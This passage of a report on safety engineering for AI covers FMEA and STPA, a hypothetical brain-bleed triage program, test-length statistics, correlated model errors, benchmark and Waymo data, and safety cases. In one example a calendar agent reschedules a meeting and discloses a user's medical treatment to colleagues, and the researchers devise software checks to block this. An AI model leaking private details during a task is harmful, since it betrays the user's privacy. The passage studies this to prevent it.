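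The worksheet is probably most useful for making people think through the process in order. The risk priority numbers are much less useful. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. For example, with severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising both severities by one point gives 256 and 216, so a small change of opinion can reorder the list.

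Shebl and colleagues also compared the findings of two FMEA teams with incident reports. The teams, at two hospitals in the same English health service trust, had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Surprisingly, neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which accounted for seven of the other nine incidents. The teams' likelihood scores also bore little relation to how often staff reported each failure. However, 22 reports is a small sample, and staff do not report every incident.

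FMEA is also harder to apply to a learned component, because it depends on dividing a system into functions and a large neural network has no obvious internal boundaries. The analyst usually has to treat the network as a single part with a few crude failure modes, such as "wrong answer". Pan and colleagues propose an "AI-FMEA" that also covers failures in the data, the tools a model uses, and the people and organisation around it. Mislabelled training data, a changed software interface and unclear rules for escalating a problem would each get a row, with a signal to reveal the failure and a control to limit it. This improves the analysis of everything around the model.

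FMEA does not help with harm that occurs when nothing has failed, because its worksheet has no natural row for a program working correctly. Whenever the program correctly moves one scan forward, other scans wait longer. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a single radiologist with software that looked for blocked arteries in the brain. Patients with one type of bleed, which the software did not look for, waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average at the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries. At settings that produced many more false alarms, the extra wait rose to about 50 minutes. These results come from a queue model and have not been confirmed clinically, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

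### System-theoretic process analysis

An STPA team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recommends drawing the system's boundary to include conditions its designers can influence, so that each hazard can become a constraint on the system's design or use. For the brain-bleed program, the loss is death or lasting injury from late treatment. The hazard is that a patient with an urgent condition waits longer than is safe, which the hospital can control. The bleed itself is not a hazard in this sense, because the hospital can't prevent it.

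The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Instructions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The program orders the queue, the radiologist reads the scans, and the department sets the staffing and the rules. According to Dobbe, each controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate model of what it controls. A simple version of the program would have no way to observe results, because it would receive no data on how long a scan had waited or what the radiologist found.

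Next, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table lists them for the action "move this scan to the front".

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing takes it | A scan with a bleed stays in the slow queue |
| It happens when it should not | A scan without a bleed goes ahead of a patient with another urgent condition |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A network backlog delays the flag for three hours |
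| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The flag disappears before anyone opens the scan |

The first row covers omissions by design. It might have prompted the two hospital teams to think of missed doses.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen, including without any fault. If the program raises false alarms at the average rate for cleared detectors, about 17,800 scans a year will be unflagged, and only 50 of these will show a bleed. A sensible radiologist will soon learn that unflagged scans are nearly always clear and may start leaving them to the end of the shift. Both the program and the radiologist are working as expected, but the 50 patients now wait longer than they would without the software. The obvious requirement is a limit on how long any scan may wait, flagged or not.

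STPA has its own weakness with learned components. The team can see that failing to flag a bleed is unsafe, but only testing can show which bleeds the model will miss. The method also produces no probabilities, so the team needs other evidence to decide which hazards to tackle first.

Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. Two repeat that reliable components and reliable software do not make a system safe. Four others are that accidents involve the whole organisation and not only a chain of events, that probabilities are not always the best way to understand risk, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and that blame gets in the way of learning. The remaining lesson, that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, is probably the most useful for writing requirements. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was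 looking at her phone. US investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Requirements such as "The driver must pay attention" and "The radiologist must not neglect unflagged scans" are poor if the job makes attention hard to sustain.

### Two ways to reach the same target

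Suppose the hospital wants to cut the harm from one patient a year to 0.2, or one patient every five years. It could ask for a better model. At a catch rate of 99 percent, the program would miss 10 bleeds instead of 50:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2

The hospital could instead keep the model and cap the waiting time. If the cap is short enough that only 0.4 percent of delays cause harm, the result is the same:

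1,000 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.2

Enforcing the cap on waiting time requires a timer for scans in the queue, a rule for what happens when time runs out, and enough radiologists to follow the rule. It doesn't require a better model, which helps because a hospital that bought the program usually can't retrain it but does control its own queue. The cap also protects patients with urgent conditions that the program isn't designed to detect. Making the same model flag scans more readily would raise the catch rate, but the extra false alarms would delay those patients further. Confirming a 99 percent catch rate also takes a large number of test scans.

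The cap also requires someone to read about 17,800 unflagged scans in time, including at night, and it won't protect anyone if the department can't staff it. The hospital would need clinical evidence that the shorter wait reduces harm fivefold. If both measures worked as calculated, the figure would fall to 0.04 a year. A team that had only done the FMEA worksheet, with "program misses a small bleed" at the top, could easily have spent its whole budget on the model.

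### Trying the methods on machine learning

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of the two methods. The participants, interviewed between June and August 2022, all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten more.

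The participants strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would both give their work more structure. Many already knew something like FMEA, but they thought it didn't cover the people and setting around a model well enough. They were good at naming failure modes but doubted that they could name them all. They liked that STPA starts with who could lose what, but found it hard to decide where the system ended. They also expected STPA to require more training and more cooperation between teams. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

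None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and most worked for large technology companies. Their first impressions are decent evidence about the obstacles to adopting these methods, but not about whether the methods find hazards. Martelaro and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from eight earlier interviews, finding that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

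Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and applied STPA to three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and text-to-image generators. The steps still applied, with some changes. The researchers counted losses of privacy and creativity as well as injury. They also found that a component's role could change. For example, the sepsis alert is advice while doctors may ignore it, but it effectively controls them once the hospital requires them to act on it. One hazard was a doctor misreading or overtrusting an alert, which testing only the model's accuracy would not reveal.

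This shows that STPA is feasible for such systems, but not that it finds more than other methods, because the researchers didn't compare it with any. It was also slow, since the insulin analysis involved monthly meetings for eight months. FMEA takes time as well. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants were too busy.

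FMEA is better for parts with known ways of failing and recorded failure rates, such as scanners, servers and data feeds. STPA is better for harm that arises from interactions between parts, or between software and the people using it. A team adding a learned component should usually start with STPA, and can then run an FMEA on whatever safeguard it has come to depend on. In the hospital, that safeguard is the clock on the queue, which could stop, restart from zero when staff move a scan between lists, or sound an alarm in an empty room.

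### Requirements on data, scenarios and operating conditions

Even a hospital that relies on the cap has to state what it expects of the model, and "catch 95 percent of bleeds" is not precise enough. If 100 of the 1,000 bleeds are of one unusual type, a model could miss half of those, catch all the others and still meet the requirement. The British audit suggests this is a practical concern, since nine of the 16 missed bleeds were of one type, subarachnoid, and eight of those nine were small or tiny.

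The National Academies committee therefore suggests starting with a scenario catalogue, a list of situations that together cover all the conditions of use. For a self-driving car, one entry might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Designers then set data requirements for each scenario, with stricter accuracy targets where an error would do more harm. For the brain-bleed program, the catalogue could include each type and size of bleed, each model of scanner, and patients who move during the scan. Past errors are a good source of entries. Motion, tumours and calcified tissue accounted for 50 of the 69 false alarms in the audit, so the training and test data should each include a minimum number of scans showing each of them. The committee wants a separate team to write the requirements for the test data, so that the designers' blind spots do not carry over into the tests.

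Scenarios also help to define the operational design domain. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. They could not divide the neural network into parts, so they divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They tested obstacle avoidance in rising wind. The drone succeeded every time at wind speeds of up to 2.25 metres per second, 95 percent of the time at 4.5, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. They attributed the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to the drone steering away too little or too much. Based on these results, they set a wind limit of 4.5 metres per second for operation and planned to add stronger wind to the training.

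The limit looks generous, because with 20 flights per test, 95 percent probably means one failure in 20. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. Checking the safety constraint revealed this problem, which the perfect success rate had hidden. The researchers did not report whether the new training worked, and an ordinary wind test might have found the same weakness without STPA. The trial does clearly show how to start with an unsafe action and derive a number that an operator can check before take-off.

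The system must also detect when it is operating outside its domain. The National Academies committee advises collecting examples from all around the edge of the domain and training a detector on them. If the brain-bleed program is for adults scanned without contrast dye, its developers would need children's scans and scans with dye, and would set the detector to catch nearly all such cases without too many false alarms. Unfamiliar inputs within the domain are harder to collect, but developers can at least vary the features they expect to change. They can also leave some known oddities, such as rare implants, out of the training data to test whether the detector flags them.

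The requirements must also state what happens to a scan that the brain-bleed program does not assess. If the scan gets no flag, it goes into the slow queue, as if the program had found it clear. It is better to require the program to mark such scans as unassessed and a person to decide how urgent they are. The cap on waiting time then covers the cases the detector misses.

### General-purpose models

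A scenario catalogue requires a stated use, which a general-purpose model does not have. Rismani and colleagues' interviewees questioned how either method would work for a large language model with no defined application, or with many. Dobbe calls such models "unsafe by design", partly because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.

Developers can list what a model must not do, such as help someone build a weapon or delete a user's files without permission, but they can't write down the correct response to every request. Researchers disagree about how much a written specification can achieve. Prohibitions alone make a weak specification, because a model that refused every request would satisfy all of them and the list can only include harms that somebody has thought of.

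Correct behaviour is much easier to define once someone chooses a particular use. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked through the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the treatment.

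The researchers adapted STPA to prevent this. They listed the people affected and what each of them valued, then identified how each value could be lost, such as privacy through a leak. They then wrote requirements and translated them into rules that ordinary software can enforce. One rule blocks any email containing event details the recipient isn't allowed to see. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change. A separate program would check each of the agent's actions before it happened, so the rules would hold even if the model didn't follow them.

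A formal model of the system confirmed that the rules blocked the leak and still let the agent reschedule meetings. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the checking program for a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for what is private, and such rules cannot ensure that the agent picks a sensible time. The researchers chose a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general one. This suggests a division of labour in which the developer of a general-purpose model writes and tests the prohibitions, and each organisation that deploys it specifies what the model must do there. The organisation then needs someone who can write such requirements, even if it never trains a model.

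### Recognising a poor hazard analysis

*Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon chapter, warns that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards, so a reviewer can't check that nothing is missing. But weak analyses have recognisable features. One is that every entry describes something breaking. If the analysis of the brain-bleed program has no entry in which the software works and a patient still comes to harm, the team has probably looked only at components. Another is a "hazard" such as "the model is inaccurate", which is a cause inside one component, not a dangerous state of the whole system. Teams that write hazards this way tend to conclude that the remedy is a more accurate model. A third is that most of the remedies are instructions for users to be careful.

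Incident records provide a more objective test. A reviewer can take the last few dozen reports from the same or a similar system and count how many of the incidents the analysis had identified. The antibiotic teams had identified 13 of 22. For a new system with no incidents of its own, the reviewer can use published audits of similar products instead.

The National Academies committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, and considers good agreement between them an important sign of validity. Rismani and colleagues recommend something similar for STPA, because the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions. Agreement is reassuring only if the teams differ enough to make different mistakes, and both antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses.

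Some analysts now use language models to draft the analysis, so they can produce a long and tidy document with little effort. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind. The hazards included unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the results. A reviewer should therefore ask which model produced the draft, what system description it was given, and who resolved the errors. The analysis should also name the product version it covers, because retraining the brain-bleed program could change which bleeds it misses and leave the analysis out of date.

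## Setting a reliability target and showing that it is met

Someone has to justify the figure in a requirement such as "catch 99 percent of bleeds" and show that the program reaches it. Established fields have fairly good ways of choosing such figures. Showing that a system meets them is harder, and testing alone is not enough for the strictest targets.

### Where targets come from

Regulators derived the reliability target for airliners from the accident record. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each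 condition may therefore occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators acknowledge in their official guidance that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, derives the reliability target for a safety function from the hazard it guards against. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high once a year, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands. The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, level 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the tank's shutdown system needs level 3. Level 4 allows between one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the limits are per hour, and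 level 4 allows between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

Structural engineers use a reliability index, β. In the simplest case, it measures how far a structure's average strength exceeds the average load, in standard deviations:

β = (μ_R − μ_E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

Here μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the strength, and μ_E and σ_E are those of the load. The main Eurocode, EN 1990, sets β at 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a 1 in 14,000 chance of structural failure. For grandstands and similar buildings it is 4.3, or about 1 in 120,000. Code writers use the index to choose the safety factors that designers apply. The index leaves out gross human error, such as failing to calculate the strength of a walkway connection, so it does not predict how often buildings fall down.

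Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, set targets by considering what users will notice and what the next improvement would cost. If a service promises to work 99.9 percent of the time, the remaining 0.1 percent is its error budget, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that has used up its budget typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability until it is back within budget. Google developed this method, which suits services whose failures are frequent enough to count and harmless enough to tolerate. A hospital could reasonably run an error budget for outages of the brain-bleed program, which do little harm. For missed bleeds, the hospital would do better to work backwards from the harm it will tolerate, as the tank's owner does. Its goal of one harmed patient in five years led to the 99 percent catch rate.

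### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate λ. The probability that it runs for a time *t* without failing is e^(−λt). A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below λ needs a test that a system failing at exactly that rate would survive with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *t* gives:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

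To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets its reliability target, the system must run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures that the target allows, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

| Target | Highest rate allowed | Failure-free test needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, each catastrophic failure condition | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
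| Level 4 function, continuous | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million hours |
| Level 4 function, on demand | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| US road deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| US reported road injuries | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete the airliner test.

The road figures come from a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked whether companies could prove self-driving cars safe by driving them. The 275 million miles, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports, would take 100 cars about 12 and a half years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. Completing those miles without a death would show only that the cars kill people no more often than human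 drivers do. A test that allowed for one death would need about 435 million miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same cars could finish an injury test in roughly two months.

"95 percent confidence" means that a system failing at exactly the maximum allowed rate would pass the test 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test and that the test resembles real use.

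### Testing the brain-bleed program

For the brain-bleed program, it makes sense to measure reliability per bleed rather than per hour. A model with a catch rate of exactly 99 percent catches *n* bleeds in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. To show a catch rate of at least 99 percent at 95 percent confidence, the model therefore has to catch 299 bleeds in a row. If the tester allows one miss, the test needs 473 bleeds.

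These tests also reject many models that are good enough:

| True catch rate | Chance of passing with 299 bleeds, no miss | Chance of passing with 473 bleeds, at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 92% |

A supplier whose model only just meets the target will nearly always fail the test. It needs a model that misses about a tenth as many bleeds as the target allows, or a much longer test. The hospital services with published results caught between 93 and 97 percent of bleeds, so none of them would have had a realistic chance of passing.

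At the invented hospital, where one scan in 20 shows a bleed, collecting 299 bleeds takes nearly 6,000 scans, or about three and a half months' worth. Experts also have to find every bleed in those scans independently of the program, since a bleed that everyone overlooked would not be counted. If the hospital wants the same assurance for each type of bleed, a type that accounts for 100 of its 1,000 bleeds a year would take three years to test, so hospitals would probably have to pool their scans.

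Repeating the test weakens it. A model with a true catch rate of 99 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so a supplier that tried 14 times with fresh scans would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. If the supplier corrected the misses and reran the same 299 scans, a pass would mainly show that the model had learned those scans. The hospital should agree on the number of attempts in advance and keep the test scans away from the supplier.

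### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers published in 1993 set out the limits of testing for software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours, which is stricter than the usual target for airliners. Engineers testing one copy of a system with that failure rate would expect to wait 1.1 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

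Butler and Finelli also considered a popular shortcut, in which programmers test software until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, and a statistical model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. They applied this to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input had fallen from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would show up more and more rarely, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

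Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system got one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take only 16 days. The brain-bleed program is closer to this than to a flight computer, because it handles about 55 scans a day and a computer could replay a year's worth fairly quickly. Testing is limited instead by the shortage of scans for which somebody knows the right answer.

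Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how confident a reasonable observer should be after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has an even chance of surviving for as long again as it was tested. After a thousand hours without a failure, its chance of surviving the next billion hours is about one in a million. After a test of practical length, an observer can be highly confident that the failure rate is as low as one per billion hours only if they were almost that confident before the test.

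Littlewood and Strigini also looked at models of a system's structure and records of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining all this evidence with testing raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not by enough. The standards have not really resolved the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of level 4 software, while another part acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate such high reliability by this kind of testing.

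### What other fields rely on instead

Established fields rely on more than a single test to show that a system meets its reliability target. Aircraft manufacturers estimate hardware failure rates by combining the recorded rates for individual parts, which fail often enough to measure. For software, they usually follow development rules instead of estimating a failure rate, and the rules are stricter when a failure could have worse consequences.

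Chemical and nuclear plants put a simple protection system behind a complicated control system. If the control system lets the pressure rise too high once in ten years, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, an accident should happen about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can check the protection system with 30,000 simulated demands, which is a lot of work but possible. Structural engineers test samples of steel and concrete, apply safety factors and have someone check the calculations. Testing ordinary buildings directly against the Eurocode target would require about 41,000 of them to stand for 50 years.

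These fields also learn from systems in service. According to the National Academies committee, the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 was so low that someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. No manufacturer could have demonstrated such a low risk before its aircraft entered service. Leveson attributes aviation's safety to slow changes in design. Slow change also keeps an older aircraft's record relevant to a new one.

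Learned components have much less of this support. Their internal parts have no failure records, and developers may retrain the components every few months. Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of the testing, but in its research agenda the National Academies committee described verification methods for neural networks as "orders of magnitude behind" the perception models then in use. It also considered existing methods unable to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. Most of the proofs concern small changes to an image rather than the changes in weather that a car has to handle.

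Of the practices in established engineering, the simple protection system carries over best to machine learning. The hospital's cap on waiting time is an example, and hospital staff could test its timer thousands of times in an afternoon.

### Backups that fail together

Backups are worth less when they tend to fail together, as obstacle detectors trained on similar data do. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses would both fail once in a million uses if their failures were independent. Real channels often share a cause of failure, such as the same power supply or the same misunderstanding in the specification. If *p* is each channel's failure probability and *s* is the share of its failures that also hit the other channel, the probability that both fail is:

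P = sp + ((1 − s)p)²

With *p* at 0.001 and *s* at 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The pair fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because the shared failures would still cause all three to fail.

The hospital could buy a second brain-bleed model and prioritize a scan if either model flags it. If each model misses 5 percent of bleeds and their failures are independent, misses would fall from 50 a year to between two and three. If the models shared a tenth of their failures, the hospital would miss seven bleeds a year, and if they shared half, it would miss 26. The higher figure is plausible because small bleeds are hard for any model to detect. The hospital would also get false alarms from both models.

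John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases. Most versions were very good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed together. The programmers had often made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Taking a majority vote among several versions still helped on average, so backups can be worth having even though the experiment is an argument against multiplying their failure probabilities.

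Engineers cannot easily establish by measurement that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that doing so at one-in-a-billion levels would take as much testing as showing that the whole system was reliable.

Language models also make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

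The more recent *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 136 families of easy questions, each with four variations on the same task. In families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61 percent of them, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few problems. The researchers had chosen questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong, but this applied to all four questions in a family, so it does not explain why the failures were concentrated on one of them.

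People may be a more independent backup than another model. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do better on the categories people found harder, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where models did poorly. This is encouraging for having a person check a model's work, provided the person pays attention.

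### How reliable language models and agents are now

Benchmarks for language models are very small by the standards of safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. An agent that completed all 26 would have shown, at 95 percent confidence, only that it fails on fewer than 11 percent of such tasks. They ran each task five times, which measures how consistent an agent is but adds no new tasks. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier check had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the answer key. A benchmark with that many errors cannot be used to confirm a very low failure rate.

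Within these limits, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Recent agents were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on the general-assistant tasks they had not clearly improved at identifying which tasks they had failed. A system that hands difficult cases to a person needs this second ability to select those cases.

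Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the rest of the time would still have a good average.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency more strictly. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 in a row.

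| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop occurs because a model has 16 chances to fail instead of one, but the scores are better than they would be if failures were independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed independently on 2.2 percent of its tries, it would have passed only about 70 percent of the families. It passed 92.4 percent because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Such predictable failures are easier for testers to find and for users to avoid. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it failed only sometimes.

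The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual human testers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, a lower score than most of the leading models got, and Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the same person would answer consistently. The exam also used questions that some model had already failed, so error rates would probably be lower on ordinary easy questions. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. A safety engineer might score them differently, because a refusal is often much safer than a wrong answer.

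Reliability on this exam is rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right for 49.7 percent of the families, and version 5.2 did so for 73.7 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the small gains Rabanser and colleagues reported, although they used longer tasks, older models and different measures. Even a perfect score on 136 families would only show a failure rate below about 2 percent. That may be enough for drafting emails, but it would not show that a model meets even a target of one failure in 1,000.

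### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide much larger samples. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of average human drivers in the five urban areas where it operates. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
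|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even nine would have been 84 percent below the human figure. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent.

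Waymo has not passed the test set by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although the total is close to the required 275 million miles. Those miles must be driven without any deaths, and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. At the national average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

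Waymo chose the method, so independent checks are valuable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute's researchers judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

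About a third of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards, and the result depends on that estimate being right for each city. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which probably understates its advantage there. But it also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't obtain the police report, which could overstate that advantage. Its main comparison excludes motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could do much better than that average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo's competitors can't be compared with human drivers in this way because they report their crashes but not their driverless mileage.

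The crash record also combines many versions of the software. This is reasonable for judging what Waymo's cars have done so far, but it makes the record weaker evidence about the next release, which may fail in new ways. To decide whether a release is safe enough, Waymo relies on tests of that version and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It does not use its crash record for this decision.

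## Writing and challenging a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It includes test results, the hazard analysis, the design and the rules for running the system. The writers have to explain how this material shows that the risk is acceptable, and a reviewer then looks for places where it fails to show that.

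### Piper Alpha and the burden of proof

On the night of 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, but Cullen thought such visits were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

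Before Cullen's 1990 report, the government wrote detailed rules for offshore platforms and sent inspectors to look for breaches. The report recommended that each operator find the major hazards on its own platform, show how it controlled them, and submit that argument to the regulator as a safety case. Regulations in 1992 made it an offence to run a platform without a safety case that the regulator had accepted. The British nuclear industry had already used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by safety and law researchers at the University of York. Safety cases have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars with learned components.

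### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The writers start with a top claim about the whole system, split it into sub-claims, and keep splitting those until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. For each claim, they give an argument that explains why its support is enough. They also state the context, such as the software version and the hospital, and any assumptions they rely on without proof.

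Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the reasoning that splits it into smaller claims, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. Assumptions go in ovals beside these shapes. The claims-arguments-evidence form uses fewer shapes and puts an argument between each claim and its support.

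Notation matters much less than whether the writers give the arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for frontier models that links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". If the evidence is that a model failed some hacking puzzles, the reader needs to know why such a model couldn't help a real criminal. The diagram leaves out that step, which is the one most likely to be wrong.

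### A safety case for the brain-bleed program

Suppose the hospital keeps its 95 percent model and caps the waiting time at one hour. (The figures are again invented.) Its top claim might be that using version 4.1 of the program to order the queue of adult head scans at this hospital leads to harm from a missed bleed no more than once in five years on average, and that no scan waits more than an hour for a radiologist.

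| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program misses at most 5 percent of bleeds | A test on 600 bleeds that the supplier had never seen, of which the program missed 20 | The test scans resemble the hospital's own |
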